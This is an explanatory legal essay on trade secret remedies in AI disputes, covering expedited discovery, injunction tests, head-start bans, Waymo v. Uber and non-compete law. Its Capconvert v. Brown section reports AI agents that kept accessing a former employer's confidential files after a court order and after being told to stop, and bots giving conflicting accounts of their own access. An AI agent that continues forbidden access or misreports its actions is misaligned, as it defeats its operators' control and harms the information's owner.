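On October 13, Judge Davila ordered faster disclosure, giving Apple part of the access it wanted. The defendants had five days to hand over material they had already collected, including forensic images, and 14 days for the rest, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Ordered to Respond to Expedited Discovery in Apple Trade Secrets Suit* (2026). The judge called Apple's worry about losing logs and metadata (data about files, such as when someone opened them) "well-taken". But he refused early access to all of OpenAI's research on metal finishes, power management and batteries. He also put off every request that used the phrase "Apple Originated Information", which he found "amorphous". An examiner also needs the owner to define the material precisely before searching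 for it.

The images have not yet settled the facts. Apple's expert concluded that in March 2026 Liu used a file containing an Apple trade secret. The defendants' expert found no evidence that Liu had used such a file with any AI platform. Both could be right, because a person can use a file without giving it to an AI platform. Apple's expert also concluded that in June Liu told Peng to have Apple-issued devices "restored" and then to use them more. Restoring a device usually erases its records, and further use can overwrite what remains. The defendants replied that Apple does not claim either of them deleted or restored anything. Davila declined to choose between the experts at this stage.

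At the hearing the next day, Apple narrowed the inspection request that Davila had called a "huge ask". Claims Journal reported that Apple's lawyer said OpenAI had a few "bad apples", not 400, and that it knew who they were. According to MacDailyNews' *OpenAI agrees not to use alleged Apple trade secrets* (2026), Davila can enforce OpenAI's promise to image 14 employees' devices.

Davila turned the agreement into an order on October 16. It bars the defendants from accessing, using or disclosing Apple's confidential information and from destroying relevant evidence. They had 14 days to submit images of employees' devices and accounts that hold Apple information, for Apple's expert to inspect. The Dispute Index's *Apple sues OpenAI over trade secrets taken by former employees* (2026) notes that the order made Apple's request for a preliminary injunction moot, so Davila never ruled on it. Apple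 still got much of what an injunction would have given it. But the search starts from devices already linked to Apple's information, so it could easily miss a copy on the laptop of a fifteenth person whom nobody suspects.

By November 28, OpenAI had countersued, accusing Apple of stealing its secrets, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI countersues Apple over alleged trade secret theft*. Apple had said in October that it found no evidence for the accusation. If OpenAI's claims go ahead, it may ask for images of Apple's devices and face the same objections it raised itself.

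### What deletion misses

The examiner's certificate does not cover devices and accounts that nobody listed, such as an old phone, a relative's computer or an account under another name. Activity records sometimes point to a copy on an unlisted device, for example by showing that someone connected an unknown USB drive. Unless the examiner gets that drive, the certificate can only record that it existed.

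Backups make deletion difficult even when everyone is honest. If Birch's servers save a snapshot every night, Alder's weights are in every snapshot taken since the engineer uploaded them. Companies often make backups impossible to alter so that an intruder cannot destroy them, which also prevents an examiner from removing a single file. Birch could destroy the whole backup, along with its own unrelated work, or keep it until it expires and promise not to restore the file. Keeping the backup would preserve Birch's work, but Birch would still have the weights until the backup expired.

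The search also misses whatever Birch has already made from the files. Wiping Alder's original weights would leave the adapted model in place, along with training code that Birch's programmers had rewritten in their own style. Birch's team would also still know which of Alder's experiments had failed.

If the engineer fully obeyed an order like Li's and Alder confirmed that every file was gone, that confirmation would end the ban on her working for a competitor. She could start at Birch the next morning, still remembering what she had read, and only the order not to use it would protect Alder.

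## Orders to stop using the knowledge, and for how long

An order to stop using stolen knowledge can cover knowledge that no examiner could delete. Birch would violate it by running a rewritten copy of Alder's code, or by following a recipe that exists only in the engineer's memory. But Birch would still have the knowledge and would have to keep choosing not to rely on it. A judge who grants such an order must also decide how much of Birch's business it applies to and when it ends.

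### The test for an injunction

An owner who wins at trial does not get an injunction automatically. The Supreme Court settled this for patents in *eBay v. MercExchange* (2006). MercExchange had won a jury verdict that eBay infringed its patent on a method of selling goods online. The appeals court for patent cases normally granted a permanent injunction to any owner who won, and the Supreme Court rejected that practice. The owner must show that:

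1. it has suffered an injury that nobody can undo later, which courts call irreparable;
2. money and other legal remedies would not make up for it;
3. the hardship to each side, weighed together, justifies an injunction;
4. an injunction would not harm the public interest.

Federal judges apply the same test to trade secrets, as Judge Wesley Hsu did in July 2025 in *Moement v. Groomore*, a case about scheduling software for pet groomers. A jury had found that Groomore and Chunliang Lin misappropriated the source code of Moement's product. It held Lin liable for $184,846 in losses and $387,216 in gains, but set no damages against Groomore, which had filed for bankruptcy.

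In the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California's *Order re Plaintiff’s Motion for Permanent Injunction*, Hsu found that the defendants had used the code as a shortcut to a competing product. He also found that Moement would face further harm as long as they had access to the code or anything derived from it. He gave the defendants' hardship little weight, because nobody can complain of being told to stop doing something illegal. The defendants did not argue that an injunction would harm the public. Hsu decided to bar them from possessing or using the material, make them identify, quarantine and destroy it, and let Moement audit their systems once at the defendants' expense.

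He also quoted an earlier ruling that district courts "consistently conclude" that misappropriation causes irreparable harm. That is close to the automatic rule that the Supreme Court rejected. Patent judges are more careful, and Fish & Richardson's *Texas Round Up May 2026* (2026) quotes one who refused to hold that patent infringement is irreparable harm as a matter of law. Secrets may deserve more protection because a patent is already public, while a secret that spreads can never become secret again. That argument is weaker against Birch, which has good reason to hide Alder's recipe from other competitors. If Birch keeps the recipe to itself, Alder mostly loses sales, and a judge could ask why money would not cover them.

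To get an injunction before trial, the owner must show that it is likely to win the case and likely to suffer irreparable harm while it waits. Some judges have demanded too much proof. In May 2026 the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit revived PCC Airfoils' request for an injunction against a man who had worked for the engine-parts company for 26 years. According to Bloomberg Law's *Bar for Early Trade Secrets Ban Set Too High, 6th Cir. Says* (2026), the trial judge had wrongly required "clear and convincing evidence" on each factor separately, instead of asking whether the factors together clearly favored an injunction. This matters to an owner like Alder, which may have strong evidence of the theft but weak evidence of what the rival did next.

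### Banning a use or banning a product

Most injunctions forbid a rival to use the secret but let it keep selling anything that doesn't depend on it. In February 2026, for example, a New York federal judge ruled against three former employees of the software company Palantir who had joined an AI startup. The order bars them from using Palantir's confidential information for the startup and from trying to hire Palantir's staff, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Palantir AI Workers Blocked From Poaching, Using Secrets* (2026).

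Such an order is the fairer kind because it takes from the rival only what it had no right to, but it is hard to enforce. If Birch's engineers choose a training setting that matches Alder's, Alder would have to prove that they took it from the recipe, with the same kind of scarce evidence it needed to prove use in the first place.

An order to stop using a secret may not cover a product already made with it. In *Silvaco v. Intel* (2010), a California appeals court considered whether Intel had misappropriated secrets in source code by running a program that another company had built from it. Intel had only the finished program and never saw the source code. The court held that this was not use, and compared Intel to someone who eats a pie without ever using the recipe. Birch's customers are in Intel's position. Birch itself used Alder's secrets to train the model, so it is liable for the training,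 but it could argue that it stopped using them when training ended and that selling the model afterwards does not violate the order. Alder's lawyers would therefore want an order that names the model.

A production injunction stops a rival from using stolen knowledge by barring it from making the whole product. The standard example is *General Electric v. Sung* (1994), from a federal court in Massachusetts. A jury had found that the Korean company Iljin misappropriated General Electric's secrets for making saw-grade industrial diamonds. General Electric argued that a ban on using the secrets would not work, and the judge agreed. Iljin used the secrets throughout the manufacturing process, and nobody could rely on it to "unlearn" them while it went on making the same diamonds. The judge barred Iljin from producing saw-grade diamonds for seven years.

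An order like this is much easier to police, because Alder can see whether Birch is selling a model but not which settings Birch's engineers type. But the order also takes away what Birch honestly contributed, such as its own data, its computing and the work of employees who never met Alder's engineer. Justice Anthony Kennedy raised a similar concern in his separate opinion in *eBay*. He wrote that when an invention is a small component of a product, the owner may use the threat of an injunction to extract more than the invention is worth, and damages may be enough.

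The reasoning in *Sung* fits the model that Birch adapted from Alder's weights, because Birch cannot run the model without them. The model trained on the remembered recipe is harder to judge, because nobody can cut the recipe out of it, yet the recipe might have supplied only a small part of its quality. A judge would also need to define which models to ban, as "saw-grade" defined the banned product in *Sung*. An order against one named model would leave Birch free to train another with the same recipe, while an order against training any language model could close the company.

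### How long an order should last

Under the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, the model law that most US states have adopted, a court must end an injunction on request once the information is no longer secret. But it may continue the injunction for a reasonable time to remove the commercial advantage the taker would otherwise enjoy from its head start, the development time it saved by taking the secret.

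The rule draws heavily on *Winston Research v. 3M* (1965). A division of 3M had developed an unusually precise tape recorder. Several of its engineers went to a new company, Winston Research, which built a comparable machine in about fourteen months. The trial judge barred Winston from using the secrets for two years. On appeal, 3M sought a permanent ban and Winston sought none, but the Ninth Circuit upheld the two-year ban. It reasoned that an honest competitor would need roughly that long to build a successful machine once the secrets became public. A permanent ban would have kept the engineers from using their own skills, but without any ban Winston would have had a head start over competitors who had taken nothing.

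In *Lamb-Weston v. McCain* (1991), the same court upheld an eight-month injunction over a blade system for cutting spiral french fries. It said the order should last as long as the rival would have needed to develop the product lawfully, by its own work or by reverse engineering. Judge Hsu gave the same purpose in *Moement*, writing that an injunction should remove any unfair head start.

English judges call the advantage gained from misusing confidential information a "springboard". The term comes from *Terrapin v. Builders Supply*, a 1959 case about portable buildings. A manufacturer received a designer's confidential plans and then made a competing building. It argued that anyone could now learn how the designer's buildings worked by inspecting the ones on sale. The judge held that the manufacturer still could not use the plans as a springboard, because anyone starting from a finished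 building would have to take measurements, draw plans and run tests that the manufacturer had skipped. In *Roger Bullivant v. Ellis* (1987), a director had left with a card index of business contacts. The Court of Appeal held that a springboard injunction should not last longer than the advantage it is meant to cancel.

A judge setting the period has to estimate how long the rival would have taken without the theft. Alder's own development time is a poor guide, because Alder did not know at the start that its approach would work. The estimate also depends on the rival's resources. Suppose Alder tried forty changes, three of which helped, and each experiment takes a week. A rival that runs one experiment at a time needs forty weeks without Alder's records and three weeks with them, so the records save it 37 weeks. A rival that can run ten at once needs four weeks without the records and one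 week with them, so they save it three weeks. Both avoid the computing cost of the same 37 failures, but under the head-start rule the richer company would face a much shorter ban for the same theft.

Secrets about AI also lose value quickly, even when nobody discloses them. In September 2026 a Texas appeals court ruled in a dispute between CreateAI, which had wound down its US self-driving truck business, and Bot Auto, a truck company founded by CreateAI's former chief executive. The claimed secrets included CreateAI's ways of categorizing and labeling road data. Evan Brown (2026), in *What happens to a trade secret when technology moves on?*, uses the case to argue that expensive know-how for one generation of machine learning may be worth far less to a company building with the next. If Alder's recipe is likely to be obsolete in a year, the second year of a two-year ban would have little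 effect on Birch, and a six-month ban could cover most of the recipe's useful life. The judge therefore needs to know when the secret will lose its value as well as how long it would take to rediscover.

### When the clock starts

An injunction's starting date can matter as much as its length. Suppose Birch would have needed twelve months to develop a model honestly, and Alder's recipe cut this to three. Birch steals the recipe at month zero and launches in month three, and the judge grants an injunction in month eight.

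The judge could make the ban last four more months, until month twelve, when Birch would have launched without the theft. Or the judge could reason that Birch gained nine months (twelve minus three) and should now lose nine, and keep the ban in place until month seventeen.

| | Measured from the theft | Measured from the ruling | Honest competitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sells the model | Months 3 to 8, then from month 12 | Months 3 to 8, then from month 17 | From month 12 |
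| Length of the ban | 4 months | 9 months | None |
| Time on the market by month 17 | 10 months | 5 months | 5 months |

The nine-month ban gives Birch the same amount of time on the market as an honest competitor would have had. This is true whenever the ruling comes after the launch, because each month of delay gives Birch another month of sales and ends the ban a month later. The four-month ban leaves Birch with five extra months on the market. If the judge had ruled in month thirteen, a ban measured from the theft would already have expired.

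This makes the longer ban look fairer, but damages can change the comparison. If Alder also recovers the profits Birch made from month three to month eight, a nine-month ban would punish Birch twice for those months, and the shorter ban with full damages might be about right. If Birch is insolvent, as Groomore was, Alder may never collect the damages, so the ban has to provide more of the remedy.

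Delays in real cases can be much longer than eight months. Moement sued in April 2022, and Hsu ruled on the permanent injunction in July 2025. If he had based the ban only on the defendants' head start, counted from the theft, it might already have expired. He also relied on the risk that the defendants would use the code again, which lasts as long as they have it.

Whichever date the judge chooses, Birch would keep several advantages after the ban:

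- It knows which experiments failed and never has to pay for them.
- It has seen how real customers used the model for five months, and it can train on that experience if its contracts allow.
- Some of those customers may have built their own products around Birch's service and will come back.
- Its staff still know the recipe. If nobody else has found it by the time the ban ends, Birch has a secret that honest competitors lack.

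Birch also has little reason to develop a model honestly during the ban. If it started from scratch in month eight, it would finish in month twenty, three months after even the longer ban expired, so it would do better to wait. The order must cover research as well as sales. Otherwise, Birch could spend the nine months using Alder's recipe to train a better model and launch it the day the ban ends.

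### Capconvert v. Brown: agents that kept working

Companies increasingly give work to AI agents, programs that use a language model to carry out tasks with little supervision. An agent may keep reading files and running jobs after the person who started it has stopped working. In 2026 a California federal court had to decide whether this continued activity violates an order to stop.

Capconvert, a search-marketing agency, sued its former employee Benjamin Brown and his new company, Signyl. It alleged that he had secretly begun to build Signyl while he still worked at Capconvert, and had used Capconvert's confidential information to develop Signyl's machine-learning models. Capconvert soon obtained a temporary restraining order. According to Faegre Drinker's *Defendants’ AI Agent’s Actions Expose Them to Sanctions* (2026), the order barred the defendants from "interacting with, using, disclosing,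 or making available" Capconvert's information. It also covered any bots or AI agents developed, trained or prompted using that information or with reference to it.

The court turned this into a preliminary injunction on May 26. By then the evidence included what appears to be a prompt for an AI agent, quoted in *a bot maybe accessed a former employer’s trade secrets* (Tushnet, 2026). According to the prompt, the agent had broken its most important rule on February 26, which had "nearly destroyed Ben's career". The prompt was apparently meant to keep any agent Brown worked with out of Capconvert's files. Another bot's output contradicted the claim that the access had happened. Language models can produce confident but false accounts of their own actions, so only the system's logs could have resolved the disagreement.

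Signyl had existed for only a couple of months, and the court did not accept that there was no threat of harm just because Signyl had poached no clients. The court also saw little hardship for such a young company, asking "just how much would a preliminary injunction shut down?" Birch would have a much stronger hardship argument because it has paying customers and a large staff.

Capconvert then returned to court and said that the defendants were still using the agents. Its expert concluded that AI assistants used to develop Signyl's models still had access to Capconvert's information. Brown admitted that agents had continued to use the information after the restraining order, but said he had told the agent to "Stop working" and "DISABLE ALL CRONS", meaning its scheduled jobs. He argued that what remained was a background process that had kept running, along with traces of the agent shutting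 down its work and auditing itself. He also said that he had done nothing himself to violate the order.

On July 28 a magistrate judge rejected this defense. The restraining order barred Brown from using any agent that had worked with Capconvert's information, so he was responsible for making sure he did not. The judge wrote that the distinction between his conduct and the agent's "rings hollow". Describing himself as "merely a lay person" did not help Brown, because he was arguing on technical grounds that he had complied while admitting that he lacked technical expertise. Nothing showed that he had asked an expert whether his method would work.

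The judge found that the defendants had violated the restraining order and ordered them to explain why they should not be held in contempt for resisting a forensic examination of one of Brown's devices. Faegre Drinker's August 5 account mentions no penalty. A magistrate judge usually certifies the facts and a district judge decides whether to punish the contempt, unless both sides agree to let a magistrate judge decide the whole case.

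At about the same time, the Ninth Circuit took a similar view of responsibility under the federal hacking law. *Ninth Circuit: Your AI Agent Can’t Violate Hacking Law. But You Might.* (Masnick, 2026) explains that the court treated a person, not the software, as the one who gains "access" to a computer. That person was easy to identify in Brown's case because he ran his own agents. It is harder at Birch, where one engineer may have started the agent, another may have given it access to Alder's code, and a third may be reading its output without knowing where it came from. An injunction that names Birch avoids much of this problem, because the company has to control all of these engineers.

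Brown's mistake was to rely on a message to the agent, because jobs the agent started earlier can keep running without reading it. Birch would have to act from outside the agent by ending its processes, cancelling its scheduled jobs and revoking the passwords and keys that let it open files. Birch should keep the agent's logs and saved notes as evidence. It should not ask the agent to search its own files for Alder's material, because the agent would have to open the material to find it. An outside examiner can do the search under the court's supervision.

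The word "prompted" in the restraining order is very broad. If an employee pastes one page of Alder's recipe into a commercial chatbot, the underlying model does not change, and a new conversation starts without the page unless the service has saved it. If the "bot" is the saved conversation, the order stops the employee from continuing it. If the "bot" is the whole product, that one paste could stop everyone at Birch from using a service that millions of other people rely on. The July ruling concerned agents that still had access to Capconvert's information, so it does not settle which meaning applies.

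### How far downstream an order reaches

A judge can also ban what the rival made from the secret. Judge Hsu defined Moement's secret information to include anything confidential "copied or derived from, in whole or in part" its source code. Judge Lin's order against Xuechen Li likewise covered derivatives. Neither phrase specifies how much of the original must remain in a derivative. Birch might use its adapted model to generate training examples for a smaller model, then use the smaller model to help write an unrelated program. Each product would derive partly from Alder's weights, but the connection would weaken at each step.

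The EU's 2016 Trade Secrets Directive, which member states wrote into their own laws, defines infringing goods as those whose design, characteristics, functioning, production process or marketing "significantly benefits" from a misappropriated secret. The goods need not contain any of the secret. Someone who makes, sells, imports, exports or stores such goods misuses the secret if they know, or should know, that it was obtained or used unlawfully.

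This would help Alder with the model trained on the remembered recipe. Alder would have to show that the model's production significantly benefited from the recipe, and could use Birch's training records to prove it. The adapted model is an even clearer case. The unrelated program probably falls outside the definition, unless Birch could not have written it without the stolen abilities.

Judges would still find "significantly" difficult to apply, because they would have to estimate how much worse, later or more expensive the model would have been without the secret. They need the same comparison to measure a head start. Experts could make part of the estimate by comparing two small models, one trained with the recipe and one without. But results from small models do not always hold for large ones, and Birch would argue that its own engineers would have closed the gap anyway.

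It is also unclear whether a model counts as "goods". The argument is fairly simple if Birch sells customers a copy of its model, but many AI companies keep the model on their own servers and sell only its answers. If Birch did that, it could say that it provides a service and puts nothing on the market that a court could recall. Alder could still ask for a ban on using the secret, which does not depend on the definition of goods, but Birch could then argue from *Silvaco* that running a finished model does not use the recipe for making it.

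Where goods do infringe, a European court can order the company to stop making and selling them, recall them from the market, remove whatever makes them infringing, or destroy them. It must weigh the value of the secret, the conduct of the accused and the effects on third parties and the public. If the court limits a ban in time, the ban must last long enough to eliminate any commercial or economic advantage that the company could have gained from the misappropriation. This is the head-start rule in statutory form, but it is broader than the usual American formula, which covers only time saved. A European judge could therefore consider the computing costs that Birch avoided as well as the time it saved.

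## Knowledge in employees' heads

People can't forget on command, so a court can only limit what Alder's engineer does with the recipe she remembers. Violations are hard to detect because no examiner can copy her memory or compare it with Alder's files, and if she explains the recipe to a colleague over lunch, there is no record of the conversation.

She could also use the recipe without explaining it to anyone. If a colleague at Birch proposed an experiment that had failed at Alder, she could advise against it and save Birch a week of computing. Her colleagues would attribute the advice to her experience and good judgment.

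The law protects the recipe she remembers, but she may take the general skill she built up at Alder with her. Judge William Alsup drew this line in *Waymo LLC v. Uber Technologies, Inc.* (2017), in the US District Court for the Northern District of California. Waymo, Google's sister company for self-driving cars, accused Uber of copying its lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light, and claimed 121 trade secrets. One covered a general way of spacing lasers behind a lens, which Alsup dismissed as "Optics 101" and part of the "intellectual equipment" of any technical employee.

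Another of Waymo's trade secret claims concerned how laser diodes sit on a circuit board. They can overhang the board's edge, sit back from it or sit flush with it. Engineers already knew the advantages of each, so Alsup would not let Waymo claim a whole approach as a trade secret. Waymo then narrowed its claim to one exact specification, which it said had taken months of trial and error. Alsup thought this would probably qualify as a trade secret, and Uber's lidar used the same specification. An Uber engineer testified that the choice had mattered little even in Waymo's design and "was easy to type", but Alsup did not believe him.

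Alder's recipe also mixes common knowledge with possible secrets. Most engineers know that it helps to adjust a model by smaller amounts as training goes on, so Alder cannot claim that as a secret. The exact schedule that Alder found after dozens of runs may well be one, and it could be three or four numbers, just as easy to type.

### What Anthony Levandowski took to Uber

Levandowski was one of Waymo's star engineers. In the summer of 2015 he told a coworker that it would be nice to start a self-driving car company, and that Uber would be interested in buying the team behind Waymo's lidar. On December 11 he downloaded more than 14,000 confidential files to his work laptop. Three days later he connected a portable storage device to it for about eight hours, and he wiped the laptop that same week. In January 2016 he told the coworker that he planned to "replicate" Waymo's lidar at his new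 company. He founded that company, Otto, on January 15 and resigned from Waymo without notice on January 27.

Uber bought Otto in August 2016 for about $680 million and put Levandowski in charge of its self-driving work. Before the purchase, Uber had hired a forensic firm to examine his files and devices and signed an agreement with him to cooperate in defending against lawsuits. Alsup concluded that Uber knew, or should have known, that he had the files. Waymo found the downloads that autumn. In December a parts supplier mistakenly copied a Waymo employee into an email with a drawing of Uber's circuit board. Waymo thought the board closely resembled its own, and sued in February 2017.

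Searches of Uber's servers turned up none of the 14,000 files. Levandowski refused to answer most questions, citing his right against self-incrimination. Alsup thought the searches proved little, because Levandowski could keep the files on his own devices, consult them there and bring only the answers to work. He wrote that such misuse "might be virtually untraceable", since Uber could attribute any breakthrough to Levandowski's brilliance. The defense had already argued that because "He knows this stuff", Levandowski had no need to steal.

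### The order of May 2017

Alsup granted a preliminary injunction on May 11, on condition that Waymo post $5 million as security. Uber had to:

- use all its authority as an employer to stop anyone from using the downloaded material, and to get it back to Waymo or the court by May 31;
- remove Levandowski from all lidar work, do everything in its power to keep him from discussing lidar with its staff, suppliers or customers, and tell those people in writing to report any breach;
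- account under oath, by June 23, for every person who had "seen or heard" any part of the material, including what they learned, when and why;
- list, by the same date, every conversation in which Levandowski had mentioned lidar to anyone working for Uber or supplying it, down to phone calls and one-on-one talks;
- let Waymo's lawyers and one expert inspect all its current lidar work;
- keep records of its compliance and admit a special master, who could visit its buildings and monitor communications.

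Because of the word "heard," the accounting had to cover more than files. Alsup told Uber that keyword searches were not enough and that it had to interview its staff, especially anyone who had talked to Levandowski about lidar. Even if Uber did this honestly, its list of people who might have Waymo's knowledge would depend on what they remembered and were willing to admit, and they would still know whatever they had heard. By then Levandowski had led Uber's self-driving work for about nine months, and he had stepped back from lidar only the day before Uber filed its last brief.

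The limits on Levandowski covered lidar as a subject, so nobody had to decide which of his remarks contained a secret and which were ordinary expertise. That made the limits easier to supervise, but it also stopped him from using his own skills. Uber could accept this because lidar is one component of a self-driving car and the company had other work for him. Alder's engineer might have almost nothing left to do at Birch if a judge barred her from discussing model training with anyone there.

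The order also put pressure on Levandowski that a court could not apply directly. Alsup wrote that Uber, as a private employer, could threaten to fire him unless he returned the files, and that the Fifth Amendment did not excuse Uber from pressing him to do so.

Alsup refused to bar Uber from using the 121 claimed secrets. Such a ban would have effectively halted its self-driving program until trial. He would not bar the use of even the few that looked strongest, because Waymo had shown only limited misuse so far and had weakened its position by claiming too much and changing its claims. He left open a permanent injunction after trial, but the companies settled in 2018 before the jury reached a verdict.

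Uber had offered to let a court formalize Levandowski's removal from lidar, as Fortune (2017) reported, so the main restriction was a small burden. It had not volunteered the accounting or the inspections. Lisa Larrimore Ouellette, a law professor quoted in Stanford Law School's *Uber's Legal Woes Worsen*, was surprised that Waymo won an injunction at all.

### Inevitable disclosure

Alsup had strong evidence that Levandowski took files. Courts disagree about whether they can restrict someone who took nothing but knows a former employer's secrets. Under the "inevitable disclosure" doctrine, a judge can bar a person from a new job that they could not do without relying on those secrets.

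The leading case for the doctrine is *PepsiCo v. Redmond* (1995), decided by the federal appeals court in Chicago. William Redmond ran PepsiCo's soft-drink business in California. He knew its pricing plans for 1995 and the markets where it meant to spend heavily against competitors. In November 1994 he accepted a senior job at Quaker, which made the sports drink Gatorade. PepsiCo argued that he could not help using what he knew when he made decisions about Gatorade, but did not argue that he had handed Quaker a formula or a customer list.

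The trial judge barred Redmond from the job through May 1995 and from ever disclosing PepsiCo's secrets. The appeals court agreed that Redmond would rely on those secrets unless he had "an uncanny ability to compartmentalize information". It compared PepsiCo to a coach whose player leaves with the playbook to join the other team just before a big game.

The ruling has limits. The court repeated that taking a similar job with a competitor is not enough by itself to justify a ban. The trial judge had also found that Redmond could not be trusted, because he had told his superiors that he was still considering Quaker's offer when he had already accepted it. The appeals court admitted that he might only have been negotiating, but deferred to the trial judge, who had heard him testify. It said that a permanent ban on the job would have been harder to defend. PepsiCo's plans were for a particular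 year, so a ban of less than six months could cover much of the period in which they mattered. Keeping someone out of a job until his knowledge is out of date is about as close as a court can come to making him forget it.

California rejected the inevitable disclosure doctrine in *Whyte v. Schlage Lock* (2002). Doug Whyte, a sales executive at the lock maker Schlage, left to do much the same job at its competitor Kwikset. He had signed a confidentiality agreement but no non-compete, a contract not to work for competitors. Schlage accused him of keeping confidential files and lying about it, which he denied. After a court ordered him to return Schlage's material, he produced a kitchen garbage bag of shredded documents and a bag of destroyed disks, according to FindLaw's *California Court Rejects “Inevitable Disclosure Doctrine” But Acknowledges Availability of Injunctive Relief*. The trial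 judge still refused a preliminary injunction, and the appeals court upheld the refusal.

The appeals court objected that the doctrine creates an "after-the-fact covenant not to compete". Whyte had never agreed to stay away from Kwikset, and a judge would be adding that promise after he had left. Tyler Paetkau, the employers' lawyer who wrote the FindLaw article, replies that the difference between the doctrine and "threatened" misappropriation, which California judges can still stop, may be only semantic. Owners can point to the same facts for both, such as a nearly identical job, fierce competition and evasive behavior. But in California the owner needs evidence of how the person behaved. The appeals court had "serious concerns" that Whyte took or destroyed material, and would probably have upheld an injunction if the trial judge had believed Schlage.

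Most states that had considered the question by 2002 accepted some form of the doctrine. Courts had used similar reasoning before *PepsiCo*. In *Goodrich v. Wohlgemuth*, an appeals court ordered an injunction against an engineer who had moved to a competitor, although there was no evidence that he had disclosed anything (FisherBroyles, 2026). But employers have used the doctrine less often than lawyers expected after 1995 (Epstein Becker Green, *Posts tagged PepsiCo Inc. v. Redmond*).

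US Congress' *Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016* comes close to California's position. An injunction under the act may not "prevent a person from entering into an employment relationship". A judge may set conditions on the job, but only on evidence of threatened misappropriation and "not merely on the information the person knows". The injunction also may not conflict with state laws against restraints on lawful work. However, the act does not displace other laws, so a trade secret owner in Illinois can still make a PepsiCo argument under state law.

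Under the federal clause, Alder could not stop its engineer from working at Birch just because she remembers the recipe. If she had also copied the weights, a judge might bar her from training work, much as Judge Lin kept Xuechen Li from working at OpenAI until xAI could confirm that its files were gone. Judge Alsup, who issued the 2017 order in the Waymo case, had ruled in 1999 that California law does not recognize inevitable disclosure. If Levandowski had left Waymo with only what he remembered, Waymo would have had little basis for that order.

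### The case for letting people move

A rule based on what people know places the greatest burden on those who have learned the most. Only a few companies train the largest models, so an order barring Alder's engineer from working for its competitors could force her to leave her profession. She would not have been paid for accepting that restriction if she had never agreed to it.

The threat of a lawsuit can also restrict her more than the law does. Waymo claimed a principle of optics as its own, and it took a federal judge and a team of experts to reject the claim. An engineer changing jobs cannot afford to contest a claim like that, and a smaller company might withdraw its offer rather than pay to defend her. Alder would then keep her away from a competitor without proving that it had a secret.

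Competitors also benefit from employees moving in both directions. Alder presumably hired people who brought judgment they had formed at other companies. California has long refused to enforce most non-competes, yet several leading AI developers grew there. This does not prove that free movement caused their success, but it makes it hard to argue that developers must control where their staff go next in order to invest in research.

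The Economic Innovation Group, which campaigns against non-competes, says that these agreements bind nearly one in five US workers, and that a growing body of research finds they hold down wages, reduce movement between jobs and stifle innovation. Most of those workers don't know anything comparable to an AI training recipe, so this evidence applies less to a few hundred AI specialists than to the workforce as a whole.

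Alder's loss is still real, but Alder can raise the employee's pay, or limit how many people see the whole recipe, before she resigns. Those options do less harm than barring her from her profession because of what she might say. The argument for mobility is much weaker when she has copied files or lied about her plans, because the restriction is then based on something she chose to do.

### Non-compete law in 2026

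A non-compete would spare Alder most of these disputes. Alder would only have to prove that its engineer took a job the contract forbids, not that the recipe is secret or that Birch used it. Whether Alder can use a non-compete depends mainly on the state.

The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection and competition agency, tried to ban nearly all non-compete agreements. It issued a rule in May 2024, but a Texas federal court blocked it nationwide that August, two weeks before it was due to take effect. In September 2025 the commission voted 3 to 1 to drop its appeals, and in February 2026 it deleted the rule, according to the Federal Trade Commission's *Regulatory Agenda*. In *Statement of Chairman Andrew N. Ferguson* (Ferguson and Holyoak, 2025), the chairman objected, among other things, that the rule would have canceled thirty million existing contracts and overridden the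 laws of all fifty states. The agency still acts against individual non-competes it considers unlawful.

California, Minnesota, North Dakota and Oklahoma ban non-competes. Washington's ban takes effect on June 30, 2027, and will also void existing agreements (Faegre Drinker, *Washington State Bans All Noncompete Agreements Effective June 30, 2027*, 2026). Until then, Washington prohibits non-competes only for employees who earn less than about $127,000 a year (National Law Review, *Washington State Dramatically Shifts Its Restrictive Covenant Landscape*, 2026), so a well-paid AI engineer in Seattle can still be subject to one.

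Pay limits of this kind are common in the newer laws. Peak (2026) reports that at least ten states passed restrictions in 2026, and that Tennessee's covers people earning under $70,000. In October two members of Congress proposed a national ban on non-competes for people earning under $100,000 (McGreevy 2026, *GOP firebrand Luna joins California Democrat Khanna in surprising push*). None of these would cover a senior AI engineer. A Senate bill would ban most non-competes whatever the salary, but Foley & Lardner's *Noncompete Agreements in 2026* rates its chances as slim. Some state legislators want to expand the use of non-competes instead.

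### What companies do instead

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Washington Bans Nearly All Noncompete Agreements* (2026), written for employers, warns that the Washington ban will increase the theft of intellectual property. It recommends stronger confidentiality agreements, and agreements not to solicit clients or staff. An agreement about clients does not protect a training recipe. Companies have other ways to limit what a new employee passes on, but there is little evidence for them, and it comes largely from lawsuits, which rarely arise when a precaution works.

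Birch could ask each new employee to sign a promise not to bring or use another company's secrets. Sameer Kshirsagar, a Waymo manager who joined Otto, had signed such promises with Otto and Uber, and he swore that he had taken no documents. Uber had no such letter from Levandowski, and Alsup counted this against the company, though he added that Levandowski's word would have been "cold comfort" anyway. Redmond's signed promise to Quaker did not save his job. These promises can help an honest company show what it told its staff, but they are poor evidence of what anyone did afterwards.

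Separating teams does more to contain what the engineer remembers, because she can pass on the recipe only by talking to someone who can use it. Birch could keep her off the training team and out of its meetings, and an outsider could check the calendars and messages. Uber told the court that it could not find any document showing that it had separated Levandowski in this way. Reassigning him later under a court order could not undo nine months of conversations. The monitoring required by the order might have caught new ones, but the case settled, and finding none would not have proved that he kept silent. Separation also makes little sense if Birch hired the engineer to train models.

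Under paid leave, which British employers call garden leave, Alder keeps paying its engineer for some months after she resigns, and she stays away from competitors while some of her knowledge goes out of date. The expense gives Alder a reason to ask for no more time than it needs, but the engineer may fall behind in a field that changes this quickly. When the leave ends, she will remember whatever is still current.

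Some confidentiality agreements between companies include a "residuals" clause, which lets the staff of the company receiving information use whatever they retain in unaided memory, as long as they do not copy documents or memorize them on purpose. The clause avoids lawsuits over what someone remembered from a meeting by permitting its use. If Alder had briefed Birch under such a clause while the two discussed a partnership, Birch's engineers could lawfully apply any part of the recipe they happened to remember. The clause would not normally cover what Alder's own engineer brings with her when she changes jobs.

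## Orders to destroy a model

A judge or regulator can order a company to destroy a model it has trained, though neither can remove a recipe from an engineer's memory. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has issued such orders since 2019. Lawyers call the remedy model deletion or algorithmic disgorgement. Disgorgement is the older rule that wrongdoers must give up what they gained. The FTC used the remedy against companies that had misused people's photos, recordings or location histories. None had stolen a competitor's secrets, so Alder would be asking a court to apply it to a different kind of wrong.

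### The FTC's orders

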